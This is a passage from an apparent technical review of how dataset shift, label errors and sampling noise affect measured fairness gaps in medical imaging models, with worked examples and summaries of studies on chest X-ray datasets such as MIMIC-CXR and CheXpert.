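In a covariate shift, the patients' features change, but the risk for a patient with given features does not (split → features → outcome). Suppose a model's scores equal patients' true risks and its threshold is 0.5. In the validation split, half of group B's patients have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk, so the TPR is 0.90, the FPR is 0.10 and the AUROC is 0.90. In the test split, half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. The prevalence is still 50% and the scores are still calibrated, but the TPR falls to 0.60, the FPR rises to 0.40 and the AUROC falls to 0.60. If the scores were imperfect, calibration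 could fail too, because patients with inaccurate scores may be more common in the test split.

In a presentation shift, images of patients with the same diagnosis differ between splits (split → image ← disease). Patients may come to hospital at an earlier stage of disease, or the hospital may have bought a new scanner. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls the first case manifestation shift and the second acquisition shift. A new scanner will change a fairness gap if one group's patients are scanned on it more often, or if the model performs less well on its images for one group. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a further kind, concept shift, in which the diagnostic criteria change, and calls it the most severe.

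Selection bias arises when a patient's presence in the data depends on the disease, the features or the group. If inclusion depends on both the disease and the features, the diagram is disease → inclusion ← features. Inclusion that depends only on the disease has the same effect as a prevalence shift, and inclusion that depends only on the features has the same effect as a covariate shift. Pfohl and colleagues find that when inclusion depends on the disease and either the features or the group, even the best possible model for each group in the selected data may be miscalibrated in the full population, by amounts that differ between groups.

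| Shift between splits | Diagram | Stable within a group | Can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | split → disease → image | TPR, FPR, AUROC | PPV, accuracy, F1, calibration |
| Covariate | split → features → outcome | Calibration, if scores equal true risks | TPR, FPR, AUROC, PPV, accuracy |
| Presentation | split → image ← disease | FPR, if only diseased patients look different | TPR, AUROC, PPV, accuracy, calibration |
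| Selection on disease and image | disease → inclusion ← image | None in general | All |

A fairness gap is sure to be stable only if the underlying measure is stable in every group. A presentation shift in one group is enough to change the gap.

### A change in case mix

Suppose a model detects 60% of mild cases and 90% of severe cases in both group A and group B. In the validation split, half of each group's cases are mild, so both groups have a TPR of 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.75. In the test split, group A's mix is the same, but 80% of group B's cases are mild. Group B's TPR is now 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.66, which is 0.09 below group A's, although the model has not changed. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes one way this could happen: hospitals scan patients at different stages of the disease because their ultrasound referral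 policies differ.

The validation gap did not show this risk, but results by severity would have. A hypothetical second model detects 72% of mild cases and 75% of severe ones in both groups. Its validation gap is also zero, but its test gap is only 0.009 because its TPR barely depends on severity.

Case mix can also hide a real gap. Suppose the model detects 55% of group B's mild cases and 85% of its severe ones, each five points lower than in group A. The validation gap is 0.05. If only a third of group B's test cases are mild, its test TPR is 0.75, the same as group A's.

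Even an identical change in both groups can change the gap in detection rates between them. If a model detects mild cases ten percentage points less often in group B than in group A, but detects severe cases equally often in both, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.08 when the share of mild cases in each group rises from 50% to 80%.

A developer who has recorded severity can check whether it explains a gap. Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match one group's distribution of a chosen variable, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. In the original example, reweighting the diseased patients to 80% mild gives a TPR of 0.66, the same as group B's, so severity accounts for the entire gap. As Pfohl and colleagues point out, the gap may still reflect a flaw in the model. The model may be poor at mild cases because its training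 data contained too few of them, or because no model could detect them, and reweighting cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Severity also matters when doctors use it to decide who gets a definitive test. Suppose group B has 50 mild and 50 severe cases, and doctors biopsy all the severe cases but only 25 of the mild ones, and the data include only patients who had a biopsy. If the model detects 90% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, its true TPR is 0.75, but its measured TPR is (45 + 15)/75 = 0.80. If doctors biopsy everyone in group A, the missing mild cases inflate only group B's TPR, so the model looks better for group B relative to group A than it is.

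Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate a model's average error in a new population when this selective testing occurs together with a covariate shift. They weight each tested patient by how many times as common such patients are in the new population, divided by the probability that doctors tested them. For example, if a type of patient is three times as common in the new population and doctors tested half of them, each tested patient of that type counts six times.

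In experiments on intensive care records, their full method, which also corrects for errors in these weights, tracked the true error more closely than methods that handled only one of the two problems. It assumes that doctors used only the recorded features to decide whom to test, and that patients with the same features have the same risk in both populations. Nobody can check either assumption directly from the data. Weighting also cannot correct for a type of patient whom doctors never tested.

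### How label errors change measured rates

Now suppose the population stays the same but some recorded diagnoses are wrong. For one patient group, let π be the true prevalence, u the share of diseased patients recorded as healthy, and v the share of healthy patients recorded as diseased. Let T and F be the model's TPR and FPR in that group, measured against the true diagnoses.

Assume for now that, among patients with the same true status, the label errors are independent of the model's score. The patients recorded as diseased are then a mixture. The model calls the truly diseased ones positive at rate T and the healthy ones positive at rate F, which gives

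measured TPR = [π(1 − u)T + (1 − π)vF] / [π(1 − u) + (1 − π)v]

and, for the patients recorded as healthy,

measured FPR = [πuT + (1 − π)(1 − v)F] / [πu + (1 − π)(1 − v)]

If a model has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, and disease prevalence is 10%, then 100 of every 1,000 patients are diseased and the model flags 80 of them on average. If the hospital records a random 5% of the 900 healthy patients as diseased, it adds 45 patients to the diseased group, and the model flags an average of 4.5 of them. The measured TPR is then 84.5/145, or about 0.58. The measured FPR is still 0.10, because the patients still recorded as healthy are a random sample of the healthy.

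Missed diagnoses have the opposite effect. If 400 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the hospital records 20% of them as healthy, the patients recorded as healthy include 80 with the disease and 600 without it. The model classifies 64 of the 80 and 60 of the 600 as positive, so the measured FPR is 124/680, or about 0.18, instead of 0.10, while the measured TPR remains 0.80.

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove a related result about decision thresholds set using wrong labels. If some positives in the disadvantaged group are mislabeled as negatives, thresholds that equalize TPR on those labels also equalize it on the correct labels, but thresholds that equalize FPR do not. If instead some negatives in the advantaged group are mislabeled as positives, thresholds that equalize FPR still equalize it on the correct labels, but thresholds that equalize TPR generally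 do not. A developer who knows which way the labels tend to be wrong therefore knows whether to trust the TPR gap or the FPR gap more.

How much label errors distort TPR and FPR depends heavily on prevalence. When a disease is rare, healthy patients mislabeled as diseased can make up a large share of the patients labeled diseased, which distorts TPR. As prevalence rises, errors in the reference diagnosis distort TPR less and FPR more, a pattern that also appears in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*.

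Two groups can therefore show a TPR gap even if their labels have the same error rates. If 5% of healthy patients are mislabelled in both groups, the measured TPR is 0.58 in a group with 10% prevalence and 0.75 in a group with 40%, a gap of 0.17 when the true gap is zero. This false gap arises from label noise without label bias, and it could be larger or smaller if the error rates differed between the groups.

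Group size does not appear in these formulas, but results for a small group depend more on which patients the hospital mislabels. This may partly explain why, in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023), random errors in test labels changed calibration more in the smallest group than in the largest.

Independent label errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. If a is the share of patients recorded as diseased who are really healthy, and b is the share recorded as healthy who are really diseased, then

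measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

In the group with 10% prevalence, a is 45/145 = 0.31 and b is zero, so a true AUROC of 0.85 gives a measured AUROC of 0.74. In the group with 40% prevalence, the same true AUROC gives a measured AUROC of 0.83.

The multiplier is the same for every model, so errors of this kind do not change which model has the best AUROC within a group, but they can change which model looks fairest. Suppose group A's labels are all correct and group B has the multiplier of 0.69 from the example.

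| Model | True AUROC, A / B | Measured AUROC, A / B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.01 |

Because of label errors, the smallest-gap rule levels down by selecting model 2, which is much worse for group A and no better for group B. Selecting by worst-group AUROC on the Pareto front avoids this, because the models perform equally well in group B and model 1 performs better in group A.

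Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) prove an extreme version of this for training in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*. They consider two groups that are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has a fixed share of both its positive and negative labels wrong. Requiring equal measured TPRs then produces a model whose TPR equals its FPR, which is no better than guessing. This happens because healthy patients mislabelled as sick pull the second group's measured TPR towards the FPR. If a model treats the groups alike, their measured TPRs can match only if its TPR and FPR are equal.

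### When the model has learned the same errors

All of these results assume that label errors are independent of the model's score. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* considers this reasonable when the test and the reference standard work by different mechanisms. Chest X-ray models often don't meet this condition, because the label comes from a radiologist's reading of the same image that the model uses, and both may miss a faint lesion. But when software misreads the word "no" in a report, the error has little to do with the image.

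Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, explains that label errors usually make a classifier look worse than it is when they are independent of the classifier's errors, and better when the two are strongly correlated. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a numerical example in which the reference test detects only half of all cases and a new test detects 80%. The new test's measured sensitivity is correct if the two tests miss patients independently, but rises to 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among diseased patients. If that correlation were present in only one patient group, the new test would show a TPR gap of 0.16 between two groups it serves equally well.

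A model trained on wrong labels can also learn to reproduce the errors. Wang and colleagues analyse the case in which the model's output depends on a patient's true status only through the recorded label. The true TPR is then

true TPR = (1 − u) × measured TPR + u × measured FPR

In the group with 40% prevalence, where the hospital missed 20% of diseased patients, the measured TPR was 0.80 and the measured FPR was 0.18. If the label errors are independent of the score, the true TPR is also 0.80. If the model has learned the errors, the true TPR is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 0.68. In that case, a second group with correct labels and the same measured rates would seem equally well served, even though its true TPR would be 0.12 higher.

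Wang and colleagues assume that label errors are random among patients in the same group with the same true status. This assumption fits poorly with their formula when applied to held-out patients, because no model can predict which labels a random process will change. The formula suits errors that depend on something visible in the image, such as small lesions that radiologists regularly overlook. It also suits training patients whose labels the model has memorized.

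Without knowing how the errors relate to the scores, a developer can only calculate a range for the true TPR. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive this range for errors in one direction, where some positives are recorded as negatives. In the example, the hospital recorded 320 patients as diseased, and the model called 256 of them positive, so the measured TPR is 0.80. Another 80 diseased patients were recorded as healthy. The true TPR is 256/400 = 0.64 if the model called none of those 80 positive, and 336/400 = 0.84 if it called all of them positive. Compared with a correctly labelled group whose TPR is 0.80, this group's true TPR could be as much as 0.16 lower or 0.04 higher, and the measured gap would be zero either way.

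Fogliato and colleagues applied their method to US criminal justice records, in which rearrest is a proxy for reoffending. They concluded that even small label biases could cast doubt on a fairness finding.

Shared errors can also affect significance tests. Juni and colleagues scored one model's outlines of 76 neck scans twice, first against expert outlines and then against those of a second model trained on some of the same expert labels. The average Dice score, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, rose from 0.897 to 0.973. None of 63 fairness tests was significant against the expert outlines, but 11 were significant against the second model's outlines, all for age.

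The difference between age groups shrank, with the spread in median scores falling from 2.7 points out of 100 to 0.6. But scores within each age group also became about four times less variable, so the statistical tests could detect a trivial difference. Juni and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on breast MRI, described in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), where the machine-made labels had their own age bias and made a real gap look larger.

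### Errors in both splits and errors in one

If a developer randomly splits a single labelled dataset, both splits have the same kinds of label error at the same rates. In the earlier example, the two groups have 10% and 40% prevalence, and the hospital mislabels 5% of healthy patients. Apart from sampling error, the measured TPR gap is 0.17 in both the validation and test sets, so the validation gap predicts the test gap even though the true gap is zero. Collecting more patients with labels from the same source would only make the developer more certain of the false gap. Jones and Glocker point out that a model that makes no errors on an identically distributed validation set would still reflect this kind of bias.

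Shared label errors can also hide a widening fairness gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a case from a face-image segmentation experiment in which more label corruption reduced the measured gap from 11.4 to 10.0 points while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0.

Even when shared errors leave the order of the models unchanged, they make that order harder to detect. With a multiplier of 0.69, differences in AUROC between models shrink by about a third, and their variance falls by about half. Sampling error does not shrink with them, so the expected correlation between validation and test results is lower.

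Labeling the validation and test splits differently can alone change the measured gap. Suppose software labels the validation split with the same 5% error, and experts label the test split perfectly. The measured gap falls from 0.17 to zero, and the developer may conclude that the model is fairer on new patients. If the label sources were reversed, a fair model would seem to become unfair. The CheXpert splits that Cherepanova and colleagues used had this problem, because radiologists labeled only the test split.

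Label errors in the validation split can also change the decisions patients receive if the developer uses that split to set the threshold. For example, if many of the recorded cases are healthy patients with low scores, the threshold must be lower to catch 80% of recorded cases. The lower threshold causes more false alarms in the test split, even if the test labels are perfect. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density on mammograms, found that subgroup performance differed notably depending on whether the threshold came from an unbiased validation set.

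### Does equal performance mean fairness?

Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness even when the labels are correct and the data represent the population well. Groups differ in their risk factors and rates of disease, partly because of social inequality. Therefore, even if each group had the best possible model, performance would usually differ between groups.

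In one of their simulations, half of one group has the disease and a tenth of the other does. The model sees a single measurement, which in both groups averages 1 in diseased patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. At a probability threshold of 0.5, the best model that ignores group membership has a TPR of 0.72 in both groups. The best model that uses group membership requires stronger evidence in the group where the disease is rarer, so its TPR is 0.46 in that group and 0.84 in the other.

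Yet the model with the large gap makes fewer errors in each group. Its error rate is 16%, compared with 18% for the other model, in the group where disease is common, and 7%, compared with 10%, in the group where it is rare. A developer who selected for a small TPR gap would reject the more accurate model.

A threshold of 0.5 treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors would accept for a serious disease. At a threshold of 0.1, the TPRs would be 0.98 and 0.84, so the gap would shrink but remain. Developers of imaging models also cannot always choose to ignore group membership. Jones and Glocker report that networks recognized a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.98 in CheXpert and 0.99 in MIMIC-CXR. A diagnostic model could use the same information even if nobody intended it to.

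Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. It assumes that the labels are unbiased and that predicting as accurately as possible for each group is consistent with treating the groups fairly. It also concerns the best possible model, but a real model may have a gap because it fits one group badly.

Gaps may also deserve attention before anyone has explained them. In the case-mix example, severity accounted for the entire gap, but the model still missed 34% of group B's cases, compared with 25% of group A's. *One Size Fits None* (2025) argues that subgroup evaluation is essential before clinical use because it lets doctors take a model's weaknesses into account and helps developers improve the model.

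*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a model that detects enlarged hearts and found large differences in performance between subgroups that the usual patient records do not define. The model caught 98% of enlarged hearts in one subgroup but 10% in another, and its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89. Differences in prevalence alone cannot explain these gaps, although differences in case mix might explain some of them. In one subgroup the specificity was 0.017, so the model called nearly every patient without an enlarged heart positive and is of almost no use to patients in that subgroup.

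The cause still matters for deciding what to do, and the data alone may not reveal it. Jones and Glocker argue that every fairness measure rests on causal assumptions, including ethical ones about which differences between groups a model should reflect. Suppose a screening programme finds group B's patients early, while group A's patients reach hospital only once they are seriously ill. Group B then has more mild cases in the test split, and group A has the higher TPR even though its care is worse.

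## Resampling studies: how much of a gap is chance

Formulas for sampling error assume independent observations, but medical images often aren't independent. The bootstrap avoids the problem if it resamples patients rather than images. Researchers can also repeat a study with new splits or random seeds, or compare a model's validation and test gaps directly.

### A chance baseline for 133 models

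Lotfinia and colleagues resampled the test patients of 133 models, using 702,206 images from ten public datasets. In each model, a ready-made network called an encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression turns those numbers into a score for one diagnosis. The 117 chest X-ray models pair each of nine encoders with each of 13 findings. Eight more models detect skin cancer and eight detect glaucoma. The 133 models use 13 different encoders in total. Each model has one threshold for all groups and hospitals, set to give 80% sensitivity on the validation images.

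Their test compares the observed gap with the gaps that would appear if every group had the same true performance. Suppose a model's FPR is 0.30, 0.22 and 0.18 in three groups, a gap of 0.12. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set. Some patients appear several times and others not at all, and each brings all of their images.
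2. Recalculate each group's FPR in this sample. Say the results are 0.31, 0.20 and 0.19.
3. Subtract each group's original FPR, which leaves +0.01, −0.02 and +0.01. This recentring removes the observed differences between the groups and keeps only the noise.
4. Subtract the smallest of these values from the largest, which gives a recentred gap of 0.03.
5. Repeat 1,000 times. The average recentred gap is the gap expected by chance.

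The p-value is the share of recentred gaps at least as large as the observed gap, with one added to both the number of such gaps and the total so that it is never zero. If the observed gap is 0.12 and four of the 1,000 recentred gaps are at least that large, the p-value is 5/1,001, or about 0.005. Lotfinia and colleagues ran many such tests, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the significant results.

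The model and its threshold stay fixed throughout, so the baseline accounts for chance variation in which patients were in the test set, but not in the training set or the validation set used to choose the threshold.

Among the chest X-ray datasets, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race. The table gives medians over the 117 chest X-ray models.

| Test patients | Measure | Race gap | Expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
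|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals | AUROC | 0.059 | 0.035 | 40 |
| Both hospitals | FPR | 0.210 | 0.030 | 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR | AUROC | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | FPR | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 |
| CheXpert | AUROC | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 |
| CheXpert | FPR | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 |

These figures suggest which gaps would carry over from a validation split to a test split at the same hospital. The FPR gap in MIMIC-CXR is three times what chance produces, so a second random split of similar size should show most of it. The AUROC gap in CheXpert is about as large as chance alone would produce. A second split would probably show a gap of similar size, but a different group could easily have the lowest AUROC.

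The pattern did not depend on the choice of encoder. Lotfinia and colleagues built 299 more chest X-ray models, most on encoders they had trained themselves and 13 on an encoder with random weights. None had a significant race gap in AUROC at either hospital, but 259 had a significant FPR gap in MIMIC-CXR and 140 had one in CheXpert.

### What pooling hospitals does to a gap

Pooling data from two hospitals can create a gap between groups that exists at neither hospital. Suppose a model's FPR is 0.10 for both groups at one hospital and 0.30 for both at another. If 80% of group A's healthy patients attend the second hospital and 80% of group B's attend the first, the pooled FPR is 0.26 for A and 0.14 for B. Pooling can also change an AUROC, because it adds comparisons between sick patients at one hospital and healthy patients at the other.

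In the pooled chest X-ray data, all the Hispanic or Latino patients came from MIMIC-CXR, collected in Boston, while 77% of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, collected at Stanford. Among patients without pneumothorax (collapsed lung), one model wrongly flagged 34% of X-rays from Asian patients and 11% from Hispanic or Latino patients. Some of that difference may be due to the hospital rather than race. When Lotfinia and colleagues analyzed each hospital's data separately, the median gap in false positive rate fell by almost half in MIMIC-CXR and by more than two-thirds in CheXpert. The number of models with a significant race gap in true positive rate fell from 70 in the pooled data to zero at each hospital.

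The AUROC result is harder to interpret. The number of models with a significant gap fell from 40 to zero, but the median gap within MIMIC-CXR was no smaller than the pooled one. Instead, the gap expected by chance rose from 0.035 to 0.046 because one hospital has fewer patients than two. The median gap was smaller within CheXpert, but CheXpert has only three of the four race groups, and gaps tend to be smaller with fewer groups.

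The same problem can arise within a hospital. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays of people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, but only 28% of those of people on Medicaid. When the researchers compared patients only within the same hospital, 116 of the 117 models had a significant FPR gap between insurance groups. When they also compared patients only within the same age band, only 18 models did. Again, the median gap fell, from 0.089 to 0.063, while the gap expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054.

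### Why patients are the right unit

The MIMIC-CXR test split has about four X-rays per patient. If a model always gave the same answer for all four, they would be no more informative than one, and the true standard error would be twice what a formula based on image counts gives. In practice, repeat images agree only partly, which makes the true error smaller, but some patients have far more than four images, which makes it larger.

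Lotfinia and colleagues calculated the gap expected by chance both by resampling patients and by counting images. Resampling patients gave a median value 1.18 times as large for AUROC, 1.44 times for TPR and 2.10 times for FPR. The difference is probably largest for FPR because most X-rays lack any given finding, so each patient contributes more images to the FPR than to the TPR.

They then shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A sound test at the 5% level should find a significant gap about 5% of the time. Resampling patients found one in 5.2% of FPR tests, 6.5% of TPR tests and 6.2% of AUROC tests. Counting images, as if every X-ray were independent, found one in 52% of FPR tests, 21% of TPR tests and 13% of AUROC tests.

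Lotfinia and colleagues examined 22 published studies, nine of which gave enough detail to test their gaps against chance. Four of the nine were chest X-ray studies that reported the number of images rather than patients, so Lotfinia and colleagues enlarged the chance gaps for these studies by the ratios from their own models. After this adjustment, 16 of 21 gaps in TPR or FPR were still significant. One was the 0.122 gap in missed findings that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported between groups defined by both race and sex. Chance would produce a gap of about 0.036.

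### What a non-significant gap leaves open

Only one of the 34 AUROC gaps between patient groups in the nine studies was statistically significant. It was a gap of 0.014 between the sexes in Zong and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR results, where the smaller group had 17,743 images. A skin cancer model had a gap of 0.15 between skin tones, but it was not significant because the smaller group had only 207 images.

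Lotfinia and colleagues report a critical value for each test, roughly the smallest observed gap that would give a p-value below 0.05 before correction for multiple tests. They calculate it as the average recentred gap plus 1.645 times its standard deviation. For race gaps in AUROC, the median critical value was 0.082 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.065 in CheXpert. The test would therefore often fail to detect a true gap of 0.05 in either dataset.

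To check the test's sensitivity, they shuffled the race labels and then added random noise to one group's scores. The test detected the resulting gap 25% of the time when the median AUROC gap was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078. Comparisons within the same hospital, X-ray view and age band were even less sensitive. Their median critical value was 0.143, and typically only 258 of the 1,000 resamples had images both with and without the finding in every group.

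The large number of models is less reassuring than it seems, because all 117 were tested on the same patients. If a gap in one model was missed by chance in that sample, similar gaps were probably missed in many others. The test could still detect AUROC gaps that were large enough. Within hospitals, the gap between age bands was significant in 64 of the 117 models.

To show that groups are nearly equal, researchers have to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and then rule out anything larger. For example, the pneumothorax model's pooled race gap in AUROC was 0.041, far from significant, but the 95% interval ran from 0.017 to 0.112. The upper end is probably somewhat too high, because resampling adds noise to a gap that already contains some noise. Even so, the result does not show that the true gap is below 0.05.

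### New splits and new random seeds

Resampling test patients shows how much the measured fairness gap of one finished model varies by chance. Retraining on a new split or with a new random seed also changes the model, which can change the gap too.

Concern about this variation began with data outside medicine. Friedler and colleagues compared fairness methods and found that both fairness and accuracy varied widely between random splits of the data, as reported in *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019). Schelter and colleagues traced some of this variation to the design of that comparison. Friedler and colleagues had left the ordinary models at their default settings and used the test data to choose settings for the fairness methods.

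Schelter and colleagues ran an experiment on a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, using 16 random seeds and several fairness methods. Tuning the underlying models often raised accuracy and made the fairness gaps more stable. But each test split had only 200 people, so considerable sampling error would remain even with well-tuned models.

Later work found that changing only the random seed can greatly change a model's fairness. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews studies that found this in language models. In image classification, *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found that seeds affected fairness more than the choice of hyperparameters did, and that the variation was larger for groups defined by two attributes at once. Those groups are smaller, so sampling error may explain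 part of the increase.

The best-known medical example is Forde and colleagues' study of 50 chest X-ray models, in which the TPR gap between men and women varied by as much as 0.23 for a single finding. The test data cannot establish that some seeds produce much fairer models than others, because some findings had as few as 51 test images per sex. Suppose there are 50 images per sex, and any two models disagree on 10% of them. Even if all 50 models had the same true gap, their measured gaps would typically span about 0.20. In that case, picking the seed with the smallest measured gap would not reduce the gap for new patients.

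Other studies found much smaller seed effects. In *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021), the gap in error rates had a standard deviation of 0.005 across five runs of one fairness method on a fixed split of tabular data. Lotfinia and colleagues trained each encoder with three seeds, and the largest and smallest race gaps in FPR across those seeds typically differed by 0.013. Changing the training objective moved the gap by a median of 0.041. These gaps may have varied less across seeds than Forde and colleagues' partly because FPR is calculated from the many images without a finding, and partly because three runs cover a narrower range than 50.

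Some studies vary the seed and the split together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) did this with five seeds on two small datasets, one of heart attack patients. A stronger fairness penalty consistently made predictions for similar people more alike, but the model's ability to rank people by risk was less stable. The measure of how alike those predictions are averages over everyone in the data, so its stability is weak evidence about gaps that depend on one small group.

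*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, sets thresholds on the validation split and resamples the test patients 500 times to calculate an interval for each gap within a run. It calculates a separate interval across three seeds to judge whether removing demographic information from the models' features changed the gap. With only three runs, this interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average, so only a large or very consistent change could be distinguished from chance.

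### Validation and test gaps side by side

Few papers report fairness on both the validation and test splits. Tian, He and colleagues (2026) do so in *SPARC*, for a method that masks parts of an image to hide the patient's sex while preserving signs of disease. They divided each dataset 80/10/10 and chose hyperparameters on the validation split. They measure unfairness as the mutual information between a patient's sex and the model's prediction, given the true diagnosis. It is zero when men and women have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The table gives it in thousandths.

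| Dataset | Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Ordinary training | 9.98 | 10.45 |
| TCGA-LUAD | Ordinary training | 7.28 | 7.21 |
| TCGA-LUAD | SPARC | 1.48 | 1.66 |

The agreement is close. For small gaps, this measure grows with the square of the gap, so the 5% rise in MIMIC-CXR is equivalent to a TPR gap growing from 0.050 to 0.051. Accuracy was less stable, falling from 86.2% to 84.0%.

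MIMIC-CXR is close to the ideal case for agreement between validation and test gaps, because a tenth of it is about 37,000 images, the two sexes are almost equally common, and both splits come from the same hospital with the same kind of labels. The CheXpert result of Cherepanova and colleagues is at the other extreme, with a sex gap that grew from 0.006 on validation to 0.088 on a test split of 234 images.

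The TCGA-LUAD figures deserve more caution. With n independent cases, even a perfectly fair model would score about 1/n on this measure by chance, so a value of 1.48 thousandths suggests at least several hundred cases per split. TCGA-LUAD is a lung cancer collection with several hundred patients at most, so a split with a tenth of them would be far too small. The splits therefore probably contain many images per patient. If Tian and colleagues split the data by image, the same patients could appear in both splits, making the results agree more closely than they would for separate patients.

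Another way to study the link is to shrink the validation split and measure how the test gap changes. *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2024) did this with photographs of faces rather than medical images. Its method estimates how each training image affects the gaps on the validation split, reweights the training images to close those gaps, and retrains the model. The table shows the resulting TPR gaps on the test split. In FairFace, the model recognizes gender, and the gap is between Black and white people. In CelebA, it recognizes blond hair, and the gap is between women and men.

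| Validation data used | FairFace TPR gap | CelebA TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.061 | 0.498 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0.475 |
| 25% | 0.013 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 0.015 | 0.398 |
| 100% | 0.011 | 0.315 |

On CelebA, using only a tenth of the validation split removed almost all of the benefit. CelebA has just 1,749 images of blond men, and about a tenth of its images are in the validation split, so using a tenth of that split left fewer than 20 images of blond men to learn from. On FairFace, where the groups are better balanced, using a tenth of the split still halved the gap. Using 25% of the split worked better than using 50% on both datasets, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise.

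Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical limit on the test gap that tightens as the total number of validation images grows. The CelebA result suggests that the total is the wrong number to use. A tenth of that validation split is still about 2,000 images, but very few of them are used to calculate the TPR for men.

### Tuning on the test set

If choosing a model on a validation split inflates its results, choosing it on the test split should inflate them more. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much more by training 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three text benchmarks. In each run, they drew a new random split and trained 30 models with different settings. They then compared the model with the highest validation accuracy to the model with the highest test accuracy on the test split.

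Picking the model on the test split gave an advantage on every benchmark, but usually a small one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, the average gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points, depending on the network design, or roughly half the normal variation between runs. In 48% of runs there was no gain, nearly always because both rules picked the same model. The eight network designs ranked the same under either rule.

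These results are reassuring for overall accuracy on large test sets, but they do not settle the question for gaps between small patient groups, which are measured less precisely. An accuracy of 94% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. The TPR gap in the earlier example, with 100 diseased patients in the small group, has a standard error of 4.2 points.

The study also shows the effect of smaller datasets. On MRPC, a text benchmark with 4,076 examples, the two rules tied in only 13% of runs, and the average gain was 0.99 to 1.58 points, about as large as the normal variation between runs. A TPR gap would probably vary more, because it uses only the positive cases in each group, while accuracy uses every test example.

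The stable rankings are also less relevant to choosing a fair model than they seem. Fregonara and colleagues ranked network designs by their average accuracy over 30 runs, and on CIFAR-10 the best and worst designs were three percentage points apart. A developer choosing for fairness compares individual models, usually on a single split, and their true fairness gaps may be almost identical. Fregonara and colleagues also drew settings at random, and they caution that a search guided by earlier results, as most manual tuning is, could overfit more.

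The effect could be much larger for fairness. In the earlier example of 50 candidate models that make many of the same errors, a developer who picked the model with the smallest gap on the test split would understate that model's true gap by about five percentage points.

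## Controlled experiments: changed patient mix and corrupted labels

When a fairness gap changes between two real datasets, the patients, scanners and labels have usually all changed too. Researchers can separate these causes by deliberately changing one of them. Some have resampled patients by age or edited images to imitate another scanner. Others have corrupted one group's labels or scored the same predictions against two sets of labels.

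### Training on younger patients and testing on older ones

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, varied the age difference between training and test patients in two chest X-ray tasks: finding enlarged hearts in MIMIC-CXR and fluid around the lungs in CheXpert. They divided each dataset by patient, then favoured younger patients for training and older ones for testing, at three strengths, the first of which was no shift. (Their printed sampling formula would do the reverse, so it probably contains a sign error.) They used a tenth of the training pool for validation, so the age mix of the validation patients always matched that of the training patients. They chose the threshold that maximised the difference between TPR and FPR on the validation split.

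They estimate how much the odds of a positive prediction rise with each decade of age, separately for patients with and without the finding, and combine the two into one percentage rather than reporting rates for each age group. For ordinary training on MIMIC-CXR under the strongest shift, the odds rose by about 23% per decade in patients with enlarged hearts and 42% in patients without. If a model had a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.20 at age 50, these increases would give 0.74 and 0.26 at age 60. The models therefore miss findings more often in younger patients and raise false alarms more often in older ones.

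The table shows the combined percentage for MIMIC-CXR, where lower is fairer.

| Training method | No shift | Medium shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Equal numbers from each age | 30.9 | 36.1 | 38.0 |
| Extra weight on the worst-off age group | 21.3 | 28.6 | 35.9 |
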